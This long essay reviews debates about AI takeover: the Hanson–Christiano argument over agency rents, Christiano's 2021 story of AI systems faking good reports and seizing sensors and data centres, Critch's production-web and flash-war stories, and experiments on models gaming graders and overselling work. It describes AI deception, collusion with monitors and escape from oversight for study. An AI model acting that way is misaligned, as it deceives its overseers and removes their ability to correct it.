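Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, replied to Hanson with a list of young monarchs. Edward V of England was twelve when his protector, Richard III, deposed him and then probably had him killed. The Empress Dowager Cixi put the Guangxu Emperor of China under house arrest. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, had reigned for 36 days when his chief administrator deposed him.

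Armstrong argued that Hanson had looked only at economics, where courts and rivals punish agents who go too far. In politics, agents sometimes take everything because no one is strong enough to stop them. Hanson's argument therefore assumes that institutions will still be able to control powerful AI systems, which Armstrong didn't think people could count on.

The list of monarchs is weaker evidence than it looks. As one reader pointed out, Armstrong chose cases in which the monarch lost. Armstrong also mentioned that advisers had deposed many adult emperors and tsars, which doesn't help his argument. If children and adults lose their thrones equally often, the gap in ability between ruler and adviser may not matter much, but nobody in the exchange counted how often each happened.

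Another reader made the better point that Hanson asked how agents perform on average, while Christiano worried that at least one powerful AI system might turn dangerous. Cleverer ministers could make most reigns more prosperous but the worst betrayals more damaging, and the good years would not make up for a monarch's loss of the throne.

Carlier and Davidson agreed that most models assume enforceable contracts, but they didn't think this was Hanson's main mistake. They argued that people would soon notice if they couldn't enforce contracts with AI systems, and would stop using them. That is reasonable if a system breaks its agreements from the start, but much less reassuring in a slow-then-sudden failure, where the agreements hold for years and people discover that they can't enforce them only when they can no longer do without the systems.

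### Ordinary rents and a growing share

Carlier and Davidson asked Christiano whether his scenario required enormous rents. He said it didn't. AI systems would earn rents of a typical size and use them to build influence, and the main loss would come later, when they had more influence over the future than people did. By then the problem would no longer be how well they did the work people had given them. Carlier and Davidson compared this to an agent who spends her wages on a gun and later shoots the principal, which is terrible for the principal but doesn't count as an agency rent.

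Even if Hanson is right that rents only grow in proportion to the economy, ordinary rents could be enough for people to lose most of their influence. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose AI systems keep 10 of every 100 units of income as rent and invest all of it. People receive the other 90, spend 81 and invest 9. The AI systems then add more to their wealth each year than all of humanity does, even though their rents never rise above 10% of income and people keep getting richer.

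Hanson had already accepted part of this. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* he said that AI systems might earn more than people, save the money and eventually control most capital, depending on the rules about who could own what. He called this a well-known concern and set it aside because it differed from Christiano's. The disagreement is partly about where the money would come from. Hanson later compared AI systems to slaves, whose owners took most of what they earned above subsistence, so an AI system would keep only its rents. Christiano agreed that rents were what would make AI systems rich.

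Hanson's reading of the original essay was still fair. Carlier and Davidson admitted that phrases such as "getting richer for a while" suggested that people would later become worse off in absolute terms. The researcher Ben Garfinkel seems to have read it the same way, and he offered some evidence against that prediction. Since the Industrial Revolution, people have relied on more proxies and pursued them harder, and life has kept getting better. That is a good reason to doubt that proxies ruin people's lives by default. It is weaker evidence about people's share of influence, because until now almost all the agents pursuing those proxies have been people.

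Carlier and Davidson also doubted that existing research could settle the question. They searched the literature and consulted several contract theorists, but found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Economists more often study the reverse, such as a company that exploits its customers' mistakes. A LessWrong moderator who liked their essay pointed out that they hadn't described how they searched, so readers couldn't judge what the search might have missed.

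Carlier and Davidson added that the results are brittle, since a small change in a model's assumptions can produce a very different contract. Economists also usually assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do. Carlier and Davidson accepted that rents in these models are typically modest, but thought this was little evidence about a principal who is unaware that the agent could do something catastrophic.

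Hanson was unimpressed. He said he had never claimed the literature was strong evidence against Christiano, only that people who expect AI to be radically different should argue for that view. He had seen thousands of critics complain that economic theory depends on unrealistic assumptions, and thought anyone could say the same about any theory in any field. He argued that real principals are often unaware of what their agents might do, so if this caused many problems that existing models missed, economists would have had good reason to include it in their models. He thought his critics had a mild burden to build such models themselves.

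Carlier and Davidson replied that the economists they had asked said such models mostly reproduce the assumptions people put into them. Hanson answered that supply and demand is also a simple model, and it is still useful.

Hanson is right that brittleness alone is a poor reason to ignore a field. But the lack of models with cleverer agents is a more specific problem, because a model in which every agent is already perfectly rational can't show what happens when agents get smarter. A field can produce many papers using such models and still not answer that question.

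### Treating a reward as a contract

Some researchers have tried to fill this gap by applying agency theory directly to AI. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) compares an AI system's reward function, the rule that scores its behaviour, to a contract. Nobody can write a contract that covers every situation, so people rely on law and custom for the rest. For example, a removal firm's contract might not forbid its workers to throw a piano out of the window, but everyone knows that they shouldn't. An AI system that maximises only its score won't reliably follow such unwritten terms unless someone builds it to do so.

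Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also describe a result from economics that is close to Christiano's worry about proxies. When an agent has several tasks and some are harder to measure, a strong reward for the measurable ones can make the agent neglect the others. A school that pays teachers for test scores may get better scores and less curious pupils. Hanson's literature therefore contains a version of the problem and also a remedy, which is to reward the measurable task less than one could. A school that sets its own pay can do this, but it is harder for a company whose rivals are training their systems to do as well as possible on the same measure.

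Later papers differ on who the agent is. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026), an AI agent charges for the computation it uses and chooses which language model to run and how much text to generate, so it may not choose what is best for the customer. Today that money would normally go to the company that runs the agent. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026), the agent is the language model itself, and the contract is a reward model, a second model that scores its answers. The agent receives this score instead of money.

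*Getting In Contract with Large Language Models* (2025) applies the theory to organisations that are choosing a language model. A buyer can't tell in advance how well aligned a model is, much as an employer can't tell how honest an applicant is. Economists recommend that the buyer run tests or that the other side volunteer evidence. A model that recognises the tests and behaves well until it is chosen would weaken both remedies.

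*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) discusses scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals that conflict with its users' goals. A system that is already working against its users is like a guard who sleeps on duty. One that behaves well to gain trust it plans to use later, as in the treacherous turn, is like a seller who hides a car's faults until the buyer has paid.

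Rauba and colleagues point out that people gain little from delegating a task if checking the work takes longer than doing it. They are optimistic that better rules and incentives can help, but admit it isn't clear what a contract with a language model would be. They tentatively suggest that a developer enters into one when it releases the model to the public.

Models in which the agent knows more than the principal still seem to get too little attention, given Christiano's scenario. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026), for example, studies a principal and an agent with different beliefs about how the world works, but in its model the principal knows the truth.

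### Whether language models respond to incentives

In the guard example, the guard works only when he gains from it. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested whether language models behave the same way. In a text game, a model could either earn 0.35 points by doing its own task or pay a fee to uncover a hidden danger facing another agent. Uncovering the danger won the team 1 point, and the model received a share of it. With a fee of 0.10, for example, checking earned the model more than its own task only when its share was more than 45%, although checking was always good for the team.

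Malenfant varied the fee and the share over 3,015 decisions per model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra all began checking close to the point where it started to pay. GPT-5.6 Sol never checked when its share was just below that point and always checked when it was just above.

Claude Fable 5, by contrast, checked in 97.9% of the cases where doing so lost it points, even though it understood which choice earned more. Opus did so in 46.3% of them. In their written reasons, the models sometimes mentioned the loss and gave priority to protecting the other agent. But in a version of the game where its partner's behaviour was not fixed in advance, Fable checked 55.6% of the time when checking was free and never when the fee was 0.40.

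Language models can therefore act like the guard when they have a score to maximise, but they don't have to. Training can apparently produce a model that does useful work to its own disadvantage, at least in some situations, and such a model would earn no rent from the owner's inability to watch it. The experiment provides evidence about hidden effort, but much less about whether models would try to accumulate anything, because the points disappeared when the game ended.

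### A worker with no wage and no memory

An AI system that draws no wage could still collect a rent in another form. Carlier and Davidson suggested computing power, which a system could use for its own purposes if it got more than its task required. Permissions could be another form of rent. A scheduling assistant that needs only a calendar might end up with access to its user's email and bank account because it has been reliable. Carlier and Davidson also noted that some systems are switched off after each run, so they can't save anything for later.

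*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026), a law review article, raises the more basic objection that bonuses and penalties work on people because people are self-interested, and AI systems may not be. Many of their failures come from a lack of competence, which a bonus won't fix. Developers could try to build in self-interest, but a system that cared about its own money would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for someone else, and one that cared about its own freedom would have a reason to resist shutdown.

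*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) proposes managing personal AI agents like employees. Some of these agents already have their own email addresses, long-term memory and ongoing task lists. Su would pay them in credits for computing power and give them more authority as they proved reliable. Su argues that a long relationship can partly replace close monitoring, because an agent that expects to keep its position has more to lose by shirking.

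The evidence for this is thin so far. Su ran 240 trials with two language models and told them in half of the trials that their bonus and continued employment depended on success. With the cheaper set-up, the models succeeded 86.7% of the time with this message and 90.0% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the tasks were too easy to reveal much of an effect, and the models were only told about a bonus, not given one. According to the theory, continuity should matter most when checking is weak, but in a separate simulation it raised effort by 2.2% with weak checking and 4.8% with stronger checking. Su attributes this to settings in which the agent already had enough reason to work.

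Su also warns that an agent that values continued operation would lose something if terminated, and a capable one could learn to protect itself. This complicates any attempt to solve the problem with better incentives. A system that wants nothing for itself earns no rent, but a manager can't motivate it with pay. If developers make it want credits and a long career, they give it some of the motives that Christiano feared would appear by accident.

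Memory may matter less than it seems. Suppose a bank uses a model for fraud checks and starts a fresh copy every morning. After two good years, the bank lets the model freeze accounts without approval. Today's copy remembers nothing, but it has the authority that earlier copies earned. If every copy has the same hidden goal, the model can gain influence even if no copy saves anything. The bank can take the authority back while it still has staff who can do the fraud checks.

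### How much of the objection survives

Hanson's argument is strong against the claim that delegating to smarter agents during the erosion phase will by itself make people poorer. His proportional losses are a sensible starting point, and Garfinkel's history supports it. Anyone who predicts absolute decline needs to explain why AI would break the pattern. The best candidate is that AI systems will improve at producing good-looking results faster than people improve at checking them, which would raise rents in the way the guard's fake vases do. The agency models can describe this process but can't predict which ability will improve faster.

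The argument is much weaker against the claim that people will lose their share of influence, because that can happen while rents stay modest and everyone gets richer. It does show that the claim depends on AI systems keeping something from their work, whether money, computing power or authority, and using it for their own purposes. If their owners capture everything, power may become dangerously concentrated, but the owners would hold it.

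Economists usually study agents who work or shirk under a contract that a court will enforce, but the break begins when AI systems can ignore the contract. Hanson therefore can't use modest rents to show that such a betrayal is unlikely, nor can Christiano cite the same research to show that it is likely. The most relevant finding is probably the one about coordination, since a system that defects alone is much easier to stop than several that coordinate.

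Hanson advised Carlier and Davidson to look for similarly strange situations in the past. They suggested military security, because guards have sometimes killed the kings and national leaders they were supposed to protect. A useful study would also have to count the guards who had the same opportunity and stayed loyal.

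## Christiano's 2021 story of good reports until the sensors are seized

Christiano's second scenario, *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), is a short piece of fiction about a society that handles AI quite well and keeps getting good reports until it can no longer check whether they are true. The AI systems in the story pursue roughly what their training rewarded, which is for people to look back on the results and judge them good. The failure does not require them to have a hidden ambition.

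### How people come to judge by results

Machine learning starts to run factories, warehouses and building sites, and then to design them. Automated funds pay for the expansion, relying on automated audits. At first people can follow most of this, but the designs soon become too complicated. Engineers can't explain why one robot is better than another, and investors can't evaluate the forecasts behind their own investments.

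Developers used to train a design system by asking people whether its designs looked good. Now they build what the system proposes and score it on the results. People know that their shares make money, that customers like the products and that American cities survive in war games. Slowing down seems dangerous because US defence officials fear that falling even a few years behind China would make the US irrelevant.

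Some early AI systems in the story cheat. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, which looks like an excellent investment until the client tries to withdraw the money. A factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In a war game, drones let the invaders take a city as long as the invaders help make the city look safe.

People respond sensibly. If a client eventually discovers a fraud, the adviser gets a large penalty in training. When someone corrects an audit, developers train on the corrected figures. They also check on the city by satellite instead of relying on its own communications. Ponzi schemes stop being attractive because the score for a decision now depends on what people think of it later. The systems learn that a good early number is only a clue to the final score.

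People then make after-the-fact evaluations harder to fool. They audit the auditors and back up each camera with a hundred others. When untraceable drones create a risk of theft, kidnapping and extortion, governments introduce surveillance and record-keeping that trace each attack to someone who has to pay for the damage. Hardly anyone understands how the new rules work, but cities are safe. In effect, every AI system in the world is now penalized for harming people.

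### When warnings stop meaning anything

For a while, people also train AI watchdogs to explain what could go wrong, and some of the warnings lead to real reforms. But a watchdog rewarded for finding frightening stories will find them whether or not there is any danger. As the economy gets harder to understand, people become unable to check whether the warnings are true.

Some automated auditors always report that everything is fine, while more suspicious ones always report a problem but can't demonstrate it in terms that people understand. Human inspectors can take a factory apart, but they find only unfamiliar machinery and can't tell whether it makes widgets or weapons. People can no longer tell true warnings from false ones, and they become numb to both.

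In Christiano's 2021 story, people fix each early failure, the fixes work, and the successes give them a reason to continue. This is a better explanation than the 2019 essay's of why nobody corrects the AI systems.

### Why the break leaves no trace

The forecasting systems would predict any catastrophe that cameras would record, and other systems would prevent it because it would ruin their scores. A catastrophe can therefore still happen only if no camera records it.

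In Christiano's ending, machines insert security flaws into sensors, disrupt communications and destroy other sensors too quickly for anyone to notice. They seize the data centres and replace the training data with endless good news. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

A simple illustration with invented numbers shows why the earlier fixes don't prevent this. Suppose honest work earns a system 10 points and a faked success earns 15, but the system loses 100 points if people find out. If *p* is the chance that they find out, faking earns on average:

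15 − 100 × *p*

This is more than 10 only when *p* is below 5%.

| What the system does | Chance that people find out | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | – | 10 |
| Fakes a report that people review after a week | 2% | 13 |
| Fakes a report that people review after a year | 30% | −15 |
| Tries to seize the sensors while people can still check them | 90% | −75 |
| Seizes the sensors once AI systems build and run them all | 1% | 14 |

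A longer review makes ordinary fraud not worth the risk, but it doesn't deter a complete seizure, because nobody can take the points away if the seizure succeeds. The 14 points are also an underestimate, since a system that controls the sensors could give itself a perfect score every day.

A system whose only goal is for the cameras to show happy people has a reason to control the cameras and stop people from taking them back, even if it is not hostile to people. Christiano wrote that the machines would most likely kill people incidentally while seizing the sensors, or else spend a negligible share of their resources keeping humans alive and happy but powerless.

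### What the story changes from 2019

In the 2021 story, the systems try to make things look good from beginning to end. They stop cooperating with people when complete deception becomes possible, much as Bostrom's system turned to electrodes once it could. The story has no hidden influence-seekers like those in Part II of the 2019 essay, and no war or other shock triggers the change.

Readers asked why so many competing systems would end up on the same side. Christiano answered that they would still compete, as the marketing systems of two burger chains would, but that many of them would benefit if humanity were permanently deceived. He thought they would tend to bring that about, and had no strong view on whether they would need to coordinate explicitly.

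One reader asked why a security system wouldn't expose the plan, since it could earn a large reward for doing so. Christiano agreed that this would work if people could understand the evidence. For the story to work, the plan must not look clearly bad to people even after another AI has pointed out every catch, perhaps because it depends on interactions between computer systems that nobody can follow. He admitted that this was one of the big ways the story was more pessimistic than what he actually expected.

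Christiano stressed that every AI system in the story is misaligned, including those that monitor the others, because an aligned monitor would explain the danger to people as well as it could. He therefore thought that developers could prevent the outcome by aligning individual systems. Andrew Critch, whose own stories had reminded Christiano to post this one, doubted that alignment would be enough.

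### How far Christiano believed it

Christiano's story, which he didn't offer as his main forecast, is one where alignment is harder, society is more competent and the outcome is worse than he expected. He put it at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each of those three scales. These figures don't give a probability for the whole story, but a competent society that still gets a terrible outcome is an unusual combination.

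Christiano guessed that going from a "kind of weird" world to one that AI had completely transformed would take between 3 and 30 years. In the story it takes close to 3, which felt a bit fast to him. He thought a much slower transition would be significantly less scary, mostly because people would have more time to solve the problems. The story also leaves out the huge amount of alignment research that he expected people and AI systems to be doing by then.

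He was also unsure that systems would generalise in the way the story assumes, by trying to make things look good to people. He described two alternatives:

- A system might care about the training data that reaches copies of itself. It would only have to seize the computers it runs on, not every sensor in the world.
- A system might have some unrelated goal and behave well to gain power, as in 2019. It wouldn't have to fool any sensors, as long as people couldn't take back what it controlled.

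In both cases Christiano expected failure to come somewhat earlier and extra sensors to help less. He thought some people at MIRI would find his version "super implausible" for this reason.

He also doubted that society would be as competent as the story assumes, and thought a messier future was likely, in which AI systems commit widespread fraud and theft until the institutions that should stop them collapse. Later that year he told Filan that the world's response to COVID-19 was around the 25th percentile of what he had expected, and had made him more pessimistic about how people would handle an AI crisis.

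### The employee and the performance review

Filan asked why people would keep using a fix that leaves the underlying problem in place. Christiano compared the AI system to an employee who cares only about performance reviews. Suppose a manager reviews him weekly and discovers that he faked the previous week's figures. The manager starts to judge him on whether anything looks suspicious over the next month, and the employee stops faking figures.

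The same fix works every time, and any remaining failure has to be slower or more elaborate than anything people have seen. If every known trick would come to light within five years, a five-year review looks reasonable. But the employee could still try to fool the manager permanently, so that the manager never finds out or finds out only after losing control of the reviews.

In the Filan interview, Christiano guessed that failure to align AI would make the future 10% to 20% worse on average, counting the cases where no such failure happens. He expected one to five years between AI that doubles human productivity and AI that makes human workers obsolete. He called the idea that training would produce systems with arbitrary hidden goals "radically more speculative" than the idea that systems would come to care about their scores.

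He returned to both ideas in a 2023 talk to machine-learning researchers, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*. The other systems would stop one that rebelled alone, so this time he also explained what might make many rebel at once. The trigger could be a war, as in the 2019 essay, a few early defections that made human control look shaky, or messages between the systems.

This partly answers Ngo's question about coordination, and it links the sudden loss of control to the gradual erosion. The more easily AI systems could overpower people together, the fewer would need to rebel before the rest joined in. Christiano put the chance of outcomes like these in the "tens of percent". Ajeya Cotra argued for a higher figure in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, saying that takeover is more likely than not if companies race ahead and a few other assumptions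 hold.

### Whether systems would care about the record

The least certain step in the story is what systems learn from hindsight. Suppose a warehouse system tampers with its recorded delivery times, and someone discovers this a month later and gives it a terrible score. The system might learn to deliver parcels on time, or it might learn that the next time it tampers with the records, it must stop anyone from sending a correction. Both lessons fit the evidence, and Christiano said it was unclear which one training would produce.

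Christiano didn't expect systems to progress steadily from small tricks to large ones, because a clever system would see that half-measures fail. The early penalties could therefore teach a system to be honest, but they risk teaching it to cheat only when it can do so on a scale that people can't correct.

An audience member suggested building systems that treat a score as evidence about what people want. A record such a system had tampered with would be worthless to it. Christiano replied that this would depend on what the system assumed at the start and how it interpreted the evidence, so the idea moves the problem to those assumptions.

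*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* distinguishes the reward number in a log file from the reward that training uses. Training wouldn't reinforce a system for changing only the log. The story therefore requires systems that care about the judgments that feed back into training, which is a more specific motivation than a general wish to look good.

The most direct test so far is Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues' *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in training, before any safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy learned that the automated grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking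 it to finish a coding task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version mostly did what it believed the grader would reward, even when its developers wanted something else. In separate coding tests, more training also made o3 follow the grader more, but had much less effect on how it chose between other authorities, such as users and leadership. This suggests that training hadn't simply made the model more suggestible.

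The result supports the first half of the link, since a model can learn to follow the judge instead of the people the judge is supposed to represent. However, the trend appeared on only some tasks, and the invented documents may have changed the models in unintended ways. A follow-up post, *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, adds that the experiment can't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants it for some later purpose. That is the difference between the 2021 story and Part II of the 2019 essay. The post tentatively suggests that current models are closer to the 2021 version.

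Evidence is much weaker for the second half of the link, that a system would care about the judgment consistently and long enough to seize the sensors. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes one researcher's experience with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On hard tasks, the models often skipped parts of the work and oversold the rest, and their write-ups sometimes fooled AI reviewers. But when he asked whether they had followed all the instructions, they typically admitted at once that they hadn't. A system devoted to getting a good record would not do that, and he attributed the behaviour more to a jumble of habits than to a single aim.

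In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), Alex Mallen points out that a system has little use for a takeover if its score arrives after one short task, because it can't overpower humanity in time. Takeover becomes a much more plausible strategy if the system treats its whole deployment as one long task. People in the story keep fixing their AI systems by using longer reviews, which address small frauds but also give a system time to attempt a takeover.

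Mallen also gives reasons for optimism. A system that wants only its current reward would probably expose itself early, for example by grabbing that reward when developers honestly offered it control of its own training in a sealed environment. If it were monitoring another copy of itself, it would probably report misbehaviour, because only reporting would earn it a reward. This defence would work until attacks became too subtle for developers to recognise, and Christiano's answer about security systems begins to apply at the same point. But if developers trained away each failure they noticed, they might end up with a more patient system.

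Most training still uses much shorter tasks than the years-long reviews in the story. But in an appendix to the Redwood Research post, Mallen argues that companies may start to train models on real customer work over long periods, partly to stop the models from overselling what they have done. A model's score could then depend on whether anyone ever notices that it cheated.

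## Critch's stories of competing automated companies and armies

Christiano's 2021 story ends badly because every AI system in it is misaligned. Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, thought competition could destroy humanity even if developers aligned each system fairly well. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he told several stories in which humanity dies out and no single person, company or machine is the cause.

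### The walk to the restaurant

A robust agent-agnostic process tends to reach the same outcome whichever people or machines carry out its steps. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one walker gets distracted, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people may take the lead and pick the route along the way. To keep one walker away from the restaurant, it may be easier to change the whole group's mind than to persuade that person to leave the others.

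Critch suspects that some AI risks are similar. Aligning or shutting down one company's system might not stop the process, and might even be harder than changing the conditions that all companies face.

He argues that a process this robust probably has a control loop, feedback that brings it back on course as a thermostat does for a room's temperature. In most of his stories the feedback comes from competition. For example, a haulage firm might keep its human dispatchers because the owner likes them. Its deliveries would cost more than its rivals', so it would lose customers until it automated or closed. Machines end up doing the dispatching in both cases, and an observer could predict that without knowing which firms would automate first.

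One reader objected that Critch assumes much of the economy will always adopt the most efficient method. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers sometimes revolt against automation. Both would slow the process and give people more time to respond, but would stop it only if the less efficient companies could survive indefinitely.

### The production web

Critch's main slow story begins with software that reads a company's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do almost all their work, including settling disputes among staff. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry.

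The most automated companies negotiate fastest, and they start to trade mainly with one another. They include firms in materials, property, construction and utilities, as well as new manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Eventually they can meet all their own needs, and Critch calls this closed network the production web. One member develops software that can do engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, machines replace nearly all the remaining workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

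Goods become very cheap. The companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Board members can't tell whether their own companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. The companies are also hard to take to court, because antitrust policy focuses on consumer welfare and consumers are getting bargains.

People eventually become certain that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival. By then the companies' facilities are well defended and provide for people's basic needs, so nobody can stop the companies, and they no longer have to appease anyone. They gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen, which their machines don't need, until humans can no longer survive.

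Critch then retells the story with different groups taking different steps:

| Version | Whose work the software takes over first | How the companies handle money | What governments do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Managers | They bypass banks | They try to audit the companies but learn little |
| 1b | Engineers | Same as 1a | Same as 1a |
| 1c | Managers | Banks automate to keep up with them | They demand detailed reports, but some relax their rules to attract business |

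In version 1c, countries with loose rules boom, and stricter countries either follow them or lose importance. Some people ask their governments to shut the companies down, but the governments find that doing so would mean fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

Humanity dies out in all three versions. They illustrate what a robust process would look like but aren't evidence that the real economy works this way, since Critch chose the endings.

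### The flash war and the flash economy

Critch also wrote two fast stories. In the flash war, two countries use AI to monitor each other's weapons and threaten total retaliation against any attack. Then one country's system malfunctions. Retaliation is automatic in version 1a, while in version 1b the system misinforms human officers, who have public orders to retaliate. Everyone dies in both versions because both countries deter major threats with major threats. Critch thought a slower war would give people more chances to make peace, although armies of autonomous robots could also kill everyone gradually.

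The flash economy is a production web that forms in about a year. It consists of decentralised autonomous organisations, which are programs that do business through automatically enforced contracts. The programs find profitable deals, arrange them by email and take a cut.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Day 1 | A fictional company called CoinMart launches a digital currency and releases free bargaining software |
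| Day 60 | Dozens of the automated organisations are in business |
| Day 90 | Many can predict how human institutions will behave and work out private information |
| Day 150 | They have deals with almost every major company |
| Month 6 | Construction has begun on mines, factories and well-defended facilities |
| Month 12 | One organisation is building 100,000 free houses a day |
| Start of year 2 | Every nuclear power agrees to disarm, after armed drones visit some of the leaders |
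| The following months | Factories that build more factories spread across the Earth |

The organisations secretly run news sites that leak true information about companies to push them into deals. They also give homeowners cars and yachts to keep them from supporting regulation. Most people are delighted, and some religious leaders call the organisations a miracle.

Each factory in the last stage takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more every day until its resources run out. If resources never ran out, one factory would become six after a day and about 60 million after ten days.

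### Where the sudden change comes

The slow stories have no obvious moment when people lose control. The sudden change comes when everyone realises that they can't shut the companies down, but they may have lost that ability years earlier without noticing. Version 1a therefore fits the slow-then-sudden pattern only loosely, because the resources also run out gradually.

The fast stories have a clearer break. One reader compared it to a treacherous turn, because the systems suddenly go wrong after people have come to rely on them. That fits the flash economy quite well, since the automated organisations spend months giving people houses and then send armed drones to some of their leaders. The organisations' goals don't change, but they no longer need permission. The comparison doesn't really fit the flash war, where a machine breaks down and neither country's system was planning a betrayal.

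The same reader thought the slow stories required more human incompetence than the fast ones, because people would have to keep using dangerous systems for years while they could still coordinate to shut them down.

### Would an aligned company harm its shareholders?

In a discussion under Critch's post, Christiano objected that the companies in the production web seemed to be misaligned in the ordinary sense. An aligned company would also automate, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as it could. But it would use the proceeds to benefit its shareholders, who need air and water. If machines can secure electricity for their factories, they could put the same effort into securing oxygen for their owners. Christiano also asked why an aligned chief executive wouldn't explain the danger to the board.

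Critch replied with the example of an automated chief executive that is well aligned at first. It meets the board regularly, and the directors correct its mistakes. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the executive to act without meeting first. It may warn the directors that its decisions will match their wishes less closely, but they tell it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would slow down too, but they fail to agree. Although the executive follows its instructions, the company drifts away from what the directors want.

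Critch also thought it was dangerous to treat alignment as all or nothing. The number 0.9999 is close to 1, but multiplied by itself a million times it is practically zero, so tiny imperfections could add up to a disaster. This is a fair warning about long chains of decisions, but the calculation assumes that errors compound and nobody corrects them.

Christiano answered that a system that keeps its owners happy with each decision while drifting further from what they want is a central example of misalignment. Another reader suggested that the disagreement depended on how hard it would be to correct the system in the meetings. If a small team could do it in a couple of days, Critch could reasonably call the system slightly misaligned. If it took a large share of the effort that went into training the system, Christiano's description would be better.

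The disagreement is partly about words, but it also affects what researchers should work on. Critch wanted more of them to study how companies and countries could bargain and cooperate. Christiano thought making individual AI systems trustworthy would do more good. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, argued that people with aligned AI could ask it to design systems that cooperate better.

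Carl Shulman thought good alignment would prevent most of these catastrophes. Honest AI advisers would tell the leaders of the US, China and other powers that everyone, including them, was about to die. These powers have regulated companies and invaded small countries for much less serious reasons, and there are few enough of them to make a deal. Shulman accepted that the US and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers, but he didn't think it likely.

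The flash war is a better example for Critch, because it doesn't require a system with the wrong goals. One reader described a version in which fairly well-aligned but incompetent systems sincerely persuade their leaders to make hair-trigger threats. Shulman doubted that leaders would irreversibly hand their weapons to AI that was so bad at predicting the consequences. The reader was less sure, because leaders might see a system succeed at many other tasks and wrongly assume it was good at this one too.

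### What it would cost to look after people

Critch's argument also depends on how much a company or country loses by caring about people. Christiano thought the loss was so small that they would barely fall behind their competitors. He imagined an economy where owners reinvest 99% of their income on average, while he reinvests 95% and spends the rest. He estimated that his share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold.

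A simple model gives an even smaller loss. If everyone earns the same return, and wealth grows in proportion to the fraction of income that people reinvest, then:

fraction of original share remaining = *G*^(*s*/*S* − 1)

Here *G* is how many times larger the economy becomes, *s* is the fraction that one owner reinvests and *S* is the average fraction. With *G* at 10,000 and *S* at 99%, the results are:

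| Fraction the owner reinvests | Fraction of original share remaining |
|---|---|
| 95% | 69% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 50% | 1% |

An owner who spends 5% of a rapidly growing income on people can therefore keep most of their influence and still look after those people very well, but one who has to spend half loses almost all influence. Christiano's argument is strong if human needs are cheap and property rights hold, but he acknowledged that a war could take an owner's wealth much faster than slow growth would.

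Critch agreed that supporting humans would take few resources in the long run, but he worried about the early years, when companies and countries might gain an advantage by giving up human control. He imagined two rival cultures that both want to preserve human values. A faction in the first culture cares only about growth and makes that culture more productive. By the time the second culture feels threatened, the first culture's leaders can no longer restrain the faction, so the second encourages a similar faction of its own.

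Christiano asked why the faction would grow faster than people who care about human welfare and invest just as much. Critch said that the easiest way for others to gain influence might be to copy the faction or invest in it. He also drew on Wei Dai's suggestion that groups with unified values can coordinate better than groups with mixed ones.

Christiano wasn't convinced, because the companies in the story compete. An American widget maker that freely shared its methods with Chinese rivals would lose business to companies that kept theirs secret. Critch answered that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if it benefited both. But companies that serve people could make the same agreement, so this doesn't explain why growth-seeking companies would win. Christiano had the better economic argument, though Critch's point about the pressure to drop slow board meetings doesn't depend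 on that dispute.

### What might change their minds

Critch and Christiano never agreed on a test. Christiano kept asking for a specific decision that an aligned company would make against its shareholders' interests, or a specific way that growth-seeking companies could cooperate better than others. A convincing example of either would seriously weaken his position, as would evidence that preserving human values takes a lot of resources even when the AI systems are aligned.

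Critch said he would want more researchers to focus on alignment if trillion-dollar companies stopped trying to make their systems do what the companies wanted. That would change his research priorities, but it wouldn't refute the production web story. Better evidence against the story would be companies that kept close human oversight of capable AI systems for years and still competed successfully with companies that gave up that oversight.

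Rohin Shah thought the catastrophe needed both misaligned systems and a failure to coordinate, so largely fixing either problem would make it implausible. Critch agreed. David Duvenaud, a co-author of the 2025 gradual disempowerment paper, later accepted that alignment might be enough, but he was still worried because competition happens at so many levels.

### The 2023 taxonomy

Critch and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, retold the production web in *TASRA* (2023) as part of a classification of large-scale AI harms. They sorted the harms by whether a single group created the technology and, if so, whether that group expected a major effect, expected harm, intended harm or acted for a state. This gives six types of risk, from harms for which nobody is primarily responsible to governments' use of AI as a weapon.

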